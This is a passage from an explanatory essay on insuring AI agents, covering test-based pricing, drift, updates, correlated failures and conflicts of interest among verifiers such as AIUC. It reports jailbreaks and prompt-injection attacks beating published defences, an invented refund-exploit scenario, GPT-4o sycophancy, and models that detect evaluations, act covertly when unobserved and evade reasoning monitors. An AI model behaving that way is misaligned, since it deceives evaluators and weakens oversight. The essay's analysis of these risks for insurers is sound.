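Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 logs of real actions by coding agents. They assigned each log to a type of customer and calculated a hypothetical loss by their own rules, with amounts scaled from 31 public incidents. In one check, they priced each of the four types of customer using data from the other three. Compared with a flat price, this reduced errors by 69% for financial customers, of whom there were only 41, and by at least 93% for each of the other types. But the prices and the losses both came from the same risk scores,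 so the check shows that the pricing rules carry over to new customers, not that they predict what an insurer would pay.

A test on 5,000 real coding logs, where the agent's success or failure was known, gives a better indication of predictive power. A failed task received a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A less transparent machine-learning model reached about 68%. These results are useful, but far from the near-perfect ranking in the simulation.

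An expert also reviewed 300 of the labels and accepted 295 unchanged. The expert saw suggested answers already filled in, which makes agreement more likely, and the review couldn't show whether the dollar amounts were right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

In the same experiment, more accurate prices did not change losses, which fell only when the system used the trace to stop a risky action or send it for review. On the real coding logs, intervening in 18.8% of tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but intervened in 51.3% of tasks. These savings are also calculated, since the researchers assumed how much loss each intervention would avoid.

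Accurate prices weren't enough to keep the simulated insurer solvent. When it charged little or nothing extra for the worst outcomes, its premiums usually failed to cover its claims and costs. Adding a charge for those outcomes raised the share of cases in which premiums were sufficient from 4.5% to 79.8% at the highest charge reported, but fewer customers bought the cover.

The method also works only for agents with a fixed job and fixed permissions, such as the shop's refund agent, because a general-purpose assistant's tasks vary too much to compare. But the experiment priced each task using that task's own log, and an insurer selling a policy has only the logs of earlier tasks. The insurer could estimate a premium from those and adjust the bill each month, or require the agent to pause when a task becomes too risky. Either way, it would need permission to read the shop's logs throughout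 the policy, which is a much bigger request than a test before the sale.

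## Why can losses in use differ from what the tests predict?

The $13,300 premium for the shop's refund agent was based on the agent failing in 0.1% of conversations with real customers, the same rate as in the test. Sampling error could make that rate wrong by a factor of two or more, but a verifier can reduce this error by running more tests. More tests of the same kind won't correct the error that arises if real customers ask different questions, or if the shop has changed the agent since the test.

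### Customers who ask different questions

An agent's failure rate depends on what people ask it. Say the agent fails on 0.82% of refund requests but on only 0.02% of everything else, and that refund requests make up 10% of the test. The overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.82% = 0.1%

In January, when people return Christmas presents, refund requests might rise to 40% of conversations. The same calculation then gives a failure rate of 0.34%, more than three times the earlier rate, although the agent has not changed. Engineers call this distribution shift, or data drift when it happens gradually. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* describes data drift as a common reason why insured models fall short of their thresholds.

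A model that hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in an independent test than its developer had reported. The developer, Epic, reported that the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a rate of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but an insurer relying on Epic's figure would still have expected the model to perform better than it did in Michigan.

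With a chatbot, the result also depends on what the user does. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong. Three language models tested alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that didn't use them. Some users left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't adopt it. The participants weren't ill themselves, so the gap could be larger or smaller for real patients. Conversations with simulated patients didn't predict these failures, so a verifier who tests a chatbot with simulated customers may miss similar ones.

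A verifier can help by reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of request. The insurer can then weight those rates by the shop's actual mix of requests, taken from its usage records, and adjust the premium each quarter. But usage records can't supply a failure rate for kinds of requests that nobody tested. If the shop starts selling to other businesses, the records will show the new customers but not how often the agent gives them wrong answers.

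### Changes after the test

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as companies adjust their models and software, and users change their habits. They want every finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met.

Some changes come from the model provider. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to make it more agreeable. Trout and colleagues recount that many users found it so sycophantic that it reinforced people's delusions, and that OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-release tests had generally looked good, but that none of its routine tests measured sycophancy. A business whose agent always uses a provider's latest version can receive a change like this without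 doing anything itself.

A provider can also cut off a customer's access to a model, which tests of the model's answers cannot predict. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

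The risk from the shop's own updates also accumulates. Suppose the shop updates the agent once a month, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the shop tests every update before release and catches four faults in five, the chance falls to 11%.

At the ten cents a conversation assumed earlier, repeating all 5,000 tests every month would cost $6,000 a year, almost half the premium, while running 500 a month would cost $600. The smaller monthly test would probably reveal a jump in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, because the expected number of failures would rise from 0.5 to five. It would usually miss a rise to 0.2%, which would still double the insurer's expected loss.

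The insurer could instead add a version clause, which requires the shop to report changes or makes cover depend on a new test. This works for changes the shop chooses to make, but less well when a provider retires a model and the shop has to switch to another within days. Suspending cover until the new model is tested would leave the shop uninsured when its agent is least familiar, but if cover continued, the insurer would be covering an agent that nobody has tested.

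### Attackers who adapt

Red teaming shows which attacks an agent resisted on the day of the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model break its rules). Most of the defences had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own evaluations, but attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Results from a fixed list of attacks are therefore a poor guide to how well a defence will hold up against someone who studies it and keeps trying.

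A successful attack also attracts imitators. If a customer discovers a message that reliably produces an undeserved $400 refund and posts it online, the share of customers trying it might rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100. With 200,000 conversations a year, the shop would then lose about $2,200 a day, and its losses would exceed the annual premium in about a week. The weakness already existed during testing, but the test couldn't show how many people would later exploit it.

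In *Anthropic's Fourth Way* (June 2026), Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asks how insurers can assess a risk when the people they rely on to evaluate models can't use the most capable ones. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to vetted partners because it could reportedly find and exploit software flaws. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) adds that the restriction may not have kept such abilities from attackers for long, since Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the same tasks. New models like these can raise a shop's risk even if its own agent doesn't change, so a version clause wouldn't be triggered.

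Quarterly tests are infrequent compared with how quickly attackers can exploit new flaws. Gallagher Re's report cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026. These figures concern ordinary software flaws, but there is little reason to expect people who attack AI agents to be slower.

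The payment system's $500 limit works better, but an attacker with 100 accounts could still take $50,000, so the shop also needs a daily cap on total refunds. That cap would also block legitimate refunds during a busy week in January, unless an employee could raise it.

### Tests the model recognises or has already seen

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may also behave differently in a test, even if nobody intended it to.

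Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being evaluated, and more when they were less aware.

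Newer models still detect tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, recorded more signs of the model detecting when testers were evaluating it. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

How much this matters to an insurer depends on the type of failure. If the shop's agent invents a refund rule because it misread a policy document, it would probably make the same mistake in a test it recognised. An agent that takes forbidden shortcuts could avoid them in a test it recognised, so the test would miss them. A test could also overstate losses if a model takes less care with payments when it detects that they are fake.

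Verifiers can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by basing scripts on real conversations, with realistic names, order numbers and delays. Grading a sample of the agent's live conversations is more reliable because those conversations are real use. But graders find mistakes only after the mistakes have affected customers. Sampling is also a slow way to find rare and expensive failures, which the insurer would rather discover in a test.

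The model may also have seen the test questions during training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of software bugs from a popular benchmark, without the code. The models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that the models had memorised some of the benchmark, in which case a high score partly measures memory.

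Gallagher Re's report argues that developers increasingly train on benchmark material, which raises scores without making models more reliable. It also points out that the top scores on several benchmarks are now close to the maximum. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on a test of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98% on a programming test. Even if training on benchmark material had not inflated these scores, they would help an insurer very little, because they would be almost the same for every customer.

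Leaked questions matter most to insurers that rely on public scores. A verifier that writes new scenarios about the shop's own refund policy largely avoids the problem. But new scenarios make it harder to compare one quarter with the next, since a worse result may only mean that the questions were harder. The verifier can keep some scenarios secret and reuse them, but after a few quarters the shop will probably have worked out what they are. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re wants evaluations to also include real inputs, deliberate attacks and repeated tests as developers update their models.

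### Working parts, failing system

Suppose the team that runs the shop's order database starts storing prices in cents instead of dollars. A customer returns a $4.50 mug, and the agent reads 450 and refunds $450. The database is correct, the model followed its instructions, and the refund is below the $500 limit, so a verifier who checked each part separately would have passed all of them.

Davis and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, to show how serious such failures can be. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots hadn't learned how to respond when it went wrong. Aerospace auditors follow the principle that evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so detecting a fault in the whole system requires testing the whole system.

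AI auditors often test below the level of the full system. Davis and colleagues cite a count of measures for responsible AI in which 57.3% targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They then screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that treated the connections between a system's parts as central. Almost two-thirds of these proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. The searches were run in November 2024, so the review doesn't cover newer programmes such as AIUC-1, which tests the agent in production. But its findings suggest that insurers should ask exactly what a verifier tested, particularly if the verifier's report contains the word "system".

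Testing the whole agent with a dummy payment system can still miss a fault like the one with the cents, because such a fault might occur in the connection to the real system. The shop could follow the test with a short trial on its real systems with a very low refund limit, say $20. This would reveal many existing mismatches at little cost, but not those that arise later.

### From a failure to a claim

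Even if the agent fails exactly as often as the test predicted, the number of claims can differ. Here is one way to arrive at the worked price's figure of one claim for every 50 failures, with invented shares at each step:

| Step | Failures left |
|---|---|
| The agent fails | 200 |
| Employees don't catch the failure | 150 |
| The customer notices it | 60 |
| The customer complains | 30 |
| The shop can't settle the complaint itself | 4 |

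A change at any step changes the number of claims. If a consumer website taught people how to check their refunds and the share of customers who notice a mistake rose from 40% to 80%, the insurer would expect eight claims instead of four. Its expected loss would double to $16,000, even though the agent would perform the same on a new test.

Some failures are hard to notice. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps running normally and gives plausible but wrong answers instead of crashing. Customers also have little reason to report a mistake that benefits them. Somebody who receives $50 too much will probably keep it, and the shop may discover the loss only when it goes through its accounts.

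Trout and colleagues recommend software that detects unusual behaviour. The software may help the shop stop a fault early, but it will also find losses that used to go unnoticed. A shop that installs it could therefore make more claims in its first year than a careless competitor, and an insurer that judged customers only by their claims might penalise the more careful shop.

Employees may catch fewer failures after a good test result. World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk* lists overreliance among the dangers of AI in finance, because good early performance leads people to trust a system too much, which weakens their oversight. In the shop, employees who hear that an independent verifier found only five failures in 5,000 conversations may stop reading refund requests closely. If they went from catching a quarter of failures to catching none, expected claims would rise by a third.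 The shop should be able to check for this in its approval logs.

Courts also influence how many failures turn into claims and how much each claim costs. A lawsuit can take years, so an insurer may have to set several years of premiums before it knows whether customers can recover money for a certain type of mistake. One appeal court ruling can then increase the liability of thousands of policyholders. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

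### One cause, many policies

Policyholders are subject to the same laws and rely on the same AI suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind most AI agents, so separately verified agents can fail together even if every verifier did a good job.

Imagine an insurer with 1,000 policies and ten expected losses a year, where each policy has a 1% chance of a loss. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from the average, is:

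√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

The insurer should usually see between seven and 13 losses, and it would see more than 18 less than once in a hundred years.

Now suppose that half the expected losses come from a shared cause, with a 1% chance each year that 500 policies fail together. The average is still ten, because 1% of 500 is five and the other five losses remain independent. But the shared cause alone has a standard deviation of:

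500 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 50

In 99 years out of 100 the insurer has about five losses, and in the other year it has about 505, almost none of them independent. If each loss costs $2,000 and 60% of premiums go towards claims, the insurer collects about $33,000 a year in premiums. The bad year costs it about $1 million, or 30 years of premiums.

The insurer's own records are likely to mislead it. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without the shared failure, and the insurer would then have seen only about five losses a year. It might conclude that its price was twice as high as necessary. A competitor with the same record could halve its price and look like the better underwriter for years.

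Selling more policies doesn't help either. The table shows the result if the insurer sells ten times as many and the shared cause still affects half of them.

| | 1,000 policies | 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation if independent | 3 (31% of expected losses) | 10 (10%) |
| Standard deviation with the shared cause | 50 (about 500%) | 500 (about 500%) |

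With the shared cause, the larger insurer faces the same relative uncertainty and a bad year that is ten times as expensive.

The 1% is invented, and nobody knows the real probability. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread from agent to agent, but that none has caused a major loss. They add that security researchers found most such weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale. One flaw, in Salesforce's Agentforce product, could have exposed customer data through every agent built on it. The suppliers behind the models are concentrated too, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google providing roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.

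There is better evidence on how large a shared technology failure can be. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports an estimate of $5 billion to $15 billion in losses from an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. A model that started giving subtly wrong answers might go on doing so for weeks, because its errors would be harder to notice than an outage, which usually ends within hours.

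Trout and colleagues argue that a failure at one provider might affect fewer policies than its market share suggests, because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Backups protect against outages, but if verifiers tested agents only with their usual models, an outage could switch thousands of verified agents to untested models at once. Verifiers could fairly easily test the backups as well, but testing would cost roughly twice as much.

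An insurer can also spread its policies among models. If the 500 exposed policies depended equally on five models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the standard deviation would fall from 50 to about 22. The real benefit may be smaller. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that companies with several AI providers can still suffer simultaneous failures because apparently independent systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. Such failures could spread across entire industries, according to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026).

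Tests could reveal some of this, but Gallagher Re's report says that current methods don't measure whether failures would affect many policyholders at once. Pocock also fears that competing for the same benchmark scores makes models more alike, "erasing useful differentiation between systems". An insurer could look for shared weaknesses by comparing the results it already receives. Suppose two shops' agents are tested on the same 10,000 conversations and each fails on 100. If the failures were independent, the agents would both fail on about one conversation. If they both fail on 80, they probably share a weakness, and the insurer should treat the two policies as partly the same risk. This method requires verifiers to use some of the same scenarios for different clients, and it can't detect faults that a provider introduces after the tests.

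For now, insurers mostly control accumulation risk by excluding widespread failures at model providers and keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues consider these tools blunt but effective. In the worked example, excluding the shared cause would cut the standard deviation from 50 to about two and let the insurer halve its premium.

The shop would then bear the excluded loss, which it can do little to prevent. Under a liability cap like OpenAI's, a shop that pays $6,000 a year for its model would recover at most 5% of a $120,000 loss caused by a defective update.

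## Does it matter who pays the verifier?

A verifier may soften its findings to please whoever pays it, whereas the errors described so far can happen even when the verifier is honest. If the shop's verifier found five failures in 5,000 conversations and reported only one, the premium would fall from $13,300 to about $2,700. The shop would save over $10,000 a year, and the insurer would collect too little to cover its expected loss of $8,000.

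A verifier can be lenient without lying, for example by writing easier scenarios or counting a doubtful answer as a pass. An outsider would struggle to show that either choice was dishonest.

### Who might pay

The company that built the agent usually pays the verifier. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Underwriting Superintelligence* that developers and businesses that build agents for their own use pay AIUC a yearly fee. He agreed with the host's guess that prices run from five figures into six. Having the developer pay is convenient because it already has the system and wants a certificate to show its customers, but it makes the verifier financially dependent on the company it is judging.

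An insurer can pay instead, or do the testing itself as Munich Re does. The insurer would then lose money if the test were too lenient. But it might be too strict if its own test also decides whether it has to pay a claim. Insurers may also hesitate to pay for a report that the customer can take to a cheaper competitor.

Paying verifiers from a common fund avoids some of these problems. American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, so a carmaker can't punish it for a bad rating by hiring another tester. Someone still has to raise the money and choose the testers.

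At AIUC, as described earlier, one firm writes the standard, tests against it and sells the insurance, and developers pay for the certification.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the verifier comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules included strong safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

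Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
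- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

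The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked simply by attracting better auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For organic waste in water that received no further treatment, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. But the average reading was 191, so a plant could make this reduction and still be far above the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions seem to have come mostly from the dirtiest plants, which face the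 regulator's harshest penalties. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time.

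Rechecking should be easier for AI than for factories, because a second verifier can test the same version of an agent, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. At the ten cents a conversation assumed earlier, repeating 5,000 tests costs $500, so rechecking one client in five would add an average of $100 per client. A single recheck may prove little. If the first verifier reported no failures and the second found five, a split that lopsided against the first would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the first reported none across ten clients and the second found 50, chance would not be a believable explanation.

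The fall in pollution is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so an honest report could be very expensive for a plant. An insurer can raise the price or refuse cover, and for a small policy like the shop's, the increase may be less than the cost of the repair. More honest reports would still help the insurer price the risk.

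### Worse websites with a seal of approval

In the 2000s, a company called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let certified sites display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether these sites were safer than others. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. Its software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Of 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of 528,457 popular sites without the seal.

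To see how this can happen, suppose there are 900 careful AI developers and 100 careless ones. Most of the careful ones have good reputations and don't need a certificate, so only 90 apply. The careless ones struggle to win customers without a certificate, so 60 apply. The verifier passes every careful applicant and rejects half the careless ones.

| | Careful | Careless | Share careless |
|---|---|---|---|
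| Certified | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Not certified | 810 | 70 | 8% |

The verifier passed every careful applicant and rejected 30 of the 60 careless ones, but an insurer would still do better to prefer developers without the certificate. The certificate is a good sign only if careless developers are less likely than careful ones to get it. Here, the verifier would have to reject more than 50 of the 60 careless applicants to meet that condition.

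TRUSTe had trouble being that strict. It relied mainly on sites' own assessments, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything. Its rules also didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send, and one certified site generated 485 emails a week to a test address. So the result may partly reflect a standard that measured the wrong things, as well as a bad mix of applicants.

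TRUSTe (2006) responded to the criticism by saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a check can improve every site that goes through it and still leave the certified group worse than average if the applicants were bad enough to begin with.

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, about 1%, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. BBBOnLine also charged applicants, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, so charging applicants doesn't necessarily make a certificate worthless. But BBBOnLine had a backlog and few members, while the more lenient TRUSTe had a larger market. BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

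The average quality of certified sites can also decline as a certificate becomes popular. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so these figures are approximate.

AIUC-1 looks more like the stricter seal, since AIUC tests the agent itself. Still, an unknown developer with an unreliable agent may need the certificate more than a famous one with a good agent. An insurer should ask how many applicants fail. Even that number may understate failures, because AIUC reviews how far a developer falls short before they sign a contract, and the weakest developers may drop out without being counted.

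### The dispute over AIUC

The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step, as Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could switch to a more generous agency. Many highly rated bonds then failed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

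AIUC also helps prepare its clients, which raises a similar concern. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that its smallest customer had two or three employees when they started, and that AIUC helped it put safeguards in place and fix the problems its tests had found. This probably made the agent safer, but it also meant AIUC was partly testing its own work. The audit firm Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant. This separation helps with the audit of controls, but AIUC still runs the technical tests.

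Some of AIUC's supporters and advisers also have an interest in the results. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). ElevenLabs gave technical advice on the standard and was the first company certified against it (Mindgard, 2026, *AIUC-1 Explained*). Advice from people who build agents should make the standard more practical, but it also gives companies a say in the standard they will be tested against.

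Kvist told Goldman, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC is also separate from the developers it tests, but they are its paying customers, while Toyota isn't a customer of the insurers' crash-test institute.

The founders' main reply is that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Kvist argued on The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC, that credit-rating agencies stood to lose people's trust over bad ratings, but little money. Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, with its pay tied to the profit on the policies, so it would receive much less or nothing after large losses. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business.

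### How much of a loss would reach AIUC?

A managing general agent normally doesn't pay claims. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, says that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and that a partner insurer would be liable for claims. AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn a bonus when losses are low.

AIUC's actual terms don't seem to be public, so this example uses invented ones to show how such a deal divides a loss. Suppose the policies bring in $10 million in premiums and the insurer has $1 million in costs. It pays the agent a fixed commission of $1.5 million, plus 20% of any profit left over. If claims come to $5 million, the profit is $2.5 million and the agent earns $2 million in total. The table compares this deal with a harsher one, closer to Dattani's description, in which the agent loses its whole commission if the policies make a loss.

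| Claims | Agent earns if only the bonus is at risk | Agent earns if everything is at risk | Agent's share of the extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2 million | $2 million | |
| $12 million | $1.5 million | $0 | 7% to 29% |
| $50 million | $1.5 million | $0 | 1% to 4% |

The agent can lose no more than the commission it would have earned, and the insurer pays the rest of the loss. The agent would therefore care a lot about whether a year is ordinary or poor, but its commission would be the same in a poor year as in a catastrophic one.

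Certification fees, however, give AIUC a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer would pay AIUC $50,000 for a certificate and $100,000 for a policy, on which AIUC would earn a $20,000 commission in a good year. If AIUC refuses the certificate, it loses $70,000. If it certifies a bad agent, it keeps the $50,000 and risks at most $20,000 on that policy. When a developer buys only the certificate, AIUC has no commission at risk. Kvist says certification and insurance customers overlap a lot, which still leaves some who buy only the certificate.

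The stronger part of the founders' reply is that AIUC could lose its insurers. An insurer sees every claim on its policies and can end the partnership if certified agents keep causing losses. This should discourage AIUC from ignoring common faults, such as wrong refunds. The threat is much less effective against rare failures that hit many policies at once, since many years may pass without one. A young company may also care more about growing quickly than about claims that arrive years later. AIUC has raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*), and investors usually expect fast growth.

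A recheck like those done in Gujarat would find a lenient test within weeks, even if nobody had yet suffered a loss. AIUC's insurers have the most money at stake, and they could order rechecks themselves.

Armilla is also a managing general agent, and Lloyd's lists it as a "coverholder", a firm that can issue policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. According to agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, Armilla evaluates AI systems and underwrites them under an agreement with Chaucer, which carries the risk. The agreement limits which risks Armilla can accept and how much cover it can offer, and Chaucer can audit its decisions. Such an audit would be most valuable if it included rerunning a sample of the tests as well as reading the files. Munich Re needs this protection less when it tests a model and carries the risk itself.

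### The authors' own interests

AIUC also has an interest in the research on AI insurance. Trout, who led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for AIUC, as do three of the co-authors, including Kvist and Dattani. The paper discloses this on its title page, with a note that only Trout necessarily endorses every claim. It recommends that insurers use standards, audits and performance tests, all of which AIUC sells. The recommendation may well be right, and the co-authors who work for insurers would have good reason to object to tests that lose their employers money. But the figures readers can check deserve more weight than the paper's judgement that insurers need this kind of verification.

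### Accreditation and rechecks

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction, would have to wait first. Standard audit terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

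Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme to decide who is qualified to audit, as do Trout and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above the programme. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created by a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of American public companies and can investigate and fine them.

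There is reason to doubt that accreditation is enough. Auditors in Gujarat needed official approval and could lose it for false reports, but 29% of their readings still falsely showed compliance. The American reforms of 2002 left companies paying their own auditors. They also didn't make companies change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the US securities regulator supported that. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

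An accreditation body would be more useful if it also paid for surprise rechecks. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which insurers, investors, AI companies and philanthropists would fund public assessments of audit quality. Insurers could start without a new law by sharing the cost of rechecking a sample of the certificates they rely on.

### What a certificate could do in court

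A government could go further and license private verifiers, often called independent verification organisations. It could withdraw a licence for poor work and offer legal protection to companies that pass the check.

AIUC-1 has no such official status. Mindgard wrote in 2026 that no law or regulator requires it, and that the certificate alone doesn't show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. A company could still present the certificate in court as evidence that it had been careful, and the other side could argue that the test had missed the fault.

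SB 813, a proposed California bill, would create a stronger incentive to seek certification. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, companies that chose to follow the standards of a private "multi-stakeholder regulatory organization" would get some protection from liability. Dattani supported outside oversight but objected that the bill didn't make companies take responsibility for the risks they create. He warned against "safe harbors", rules that shield a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. AIUC also has a commercial reason to oppose them, because a developer shielded from liability needs less liability insurance.

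The value of legal protection would depend on its form. Suppose the shop's certified agent gives a customer harmful advice, and the customer sues. If certification were a complete defence, the customer would get nothing. If it created a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume that the shop had taken reasonable care unless the customer proved otherwise. Some lawsuits would succeed, but fewer than without certification.

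An insurer would probably charge less in both cases because it would expect to pay fewer claims. Its records would show lower losses for certified agents even if those agents harmed as many customers as uncertified ones. The protection would also be worth most to the companies that expect the most lawsuits, so careless developers would apply in greater numbers, as in the example of the 60 careless applicants. The verifier would have to reject more of them for its certificate to remain a good sign that a developer is careful.

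## Do verified AI systems have fewer incidents?

Nobody seems to know yet. As of early December 2026, no insurer, certifier or regulator appears to have published the claims or incidents of verified AI systems alongside those of similar unverified ones. The nearest evidence comes from AI medical devices in the United States, where manufacturers have recalled a smaller share of the devices with a reported clinical study than of those without one. But recalls are a poor measure of harm, and manufacturers that run studies may be more careful in other ways.

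### What a fair comparison needs

Certified agents can have more incidents than uncertified ones because they handle more conversations, and large shops may be more likely to buy a certificate. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops with certified refund agents and 1,000 with uncertified ones. In a year, the certified group has 40 incidents and the uncertified group has 20. If the certified agents handled 400 million conversations and the uncertified ones handled 100 million, the certified agents had 0.1 incidents per million conversations, compared with 0.2 for the uncertified ones.

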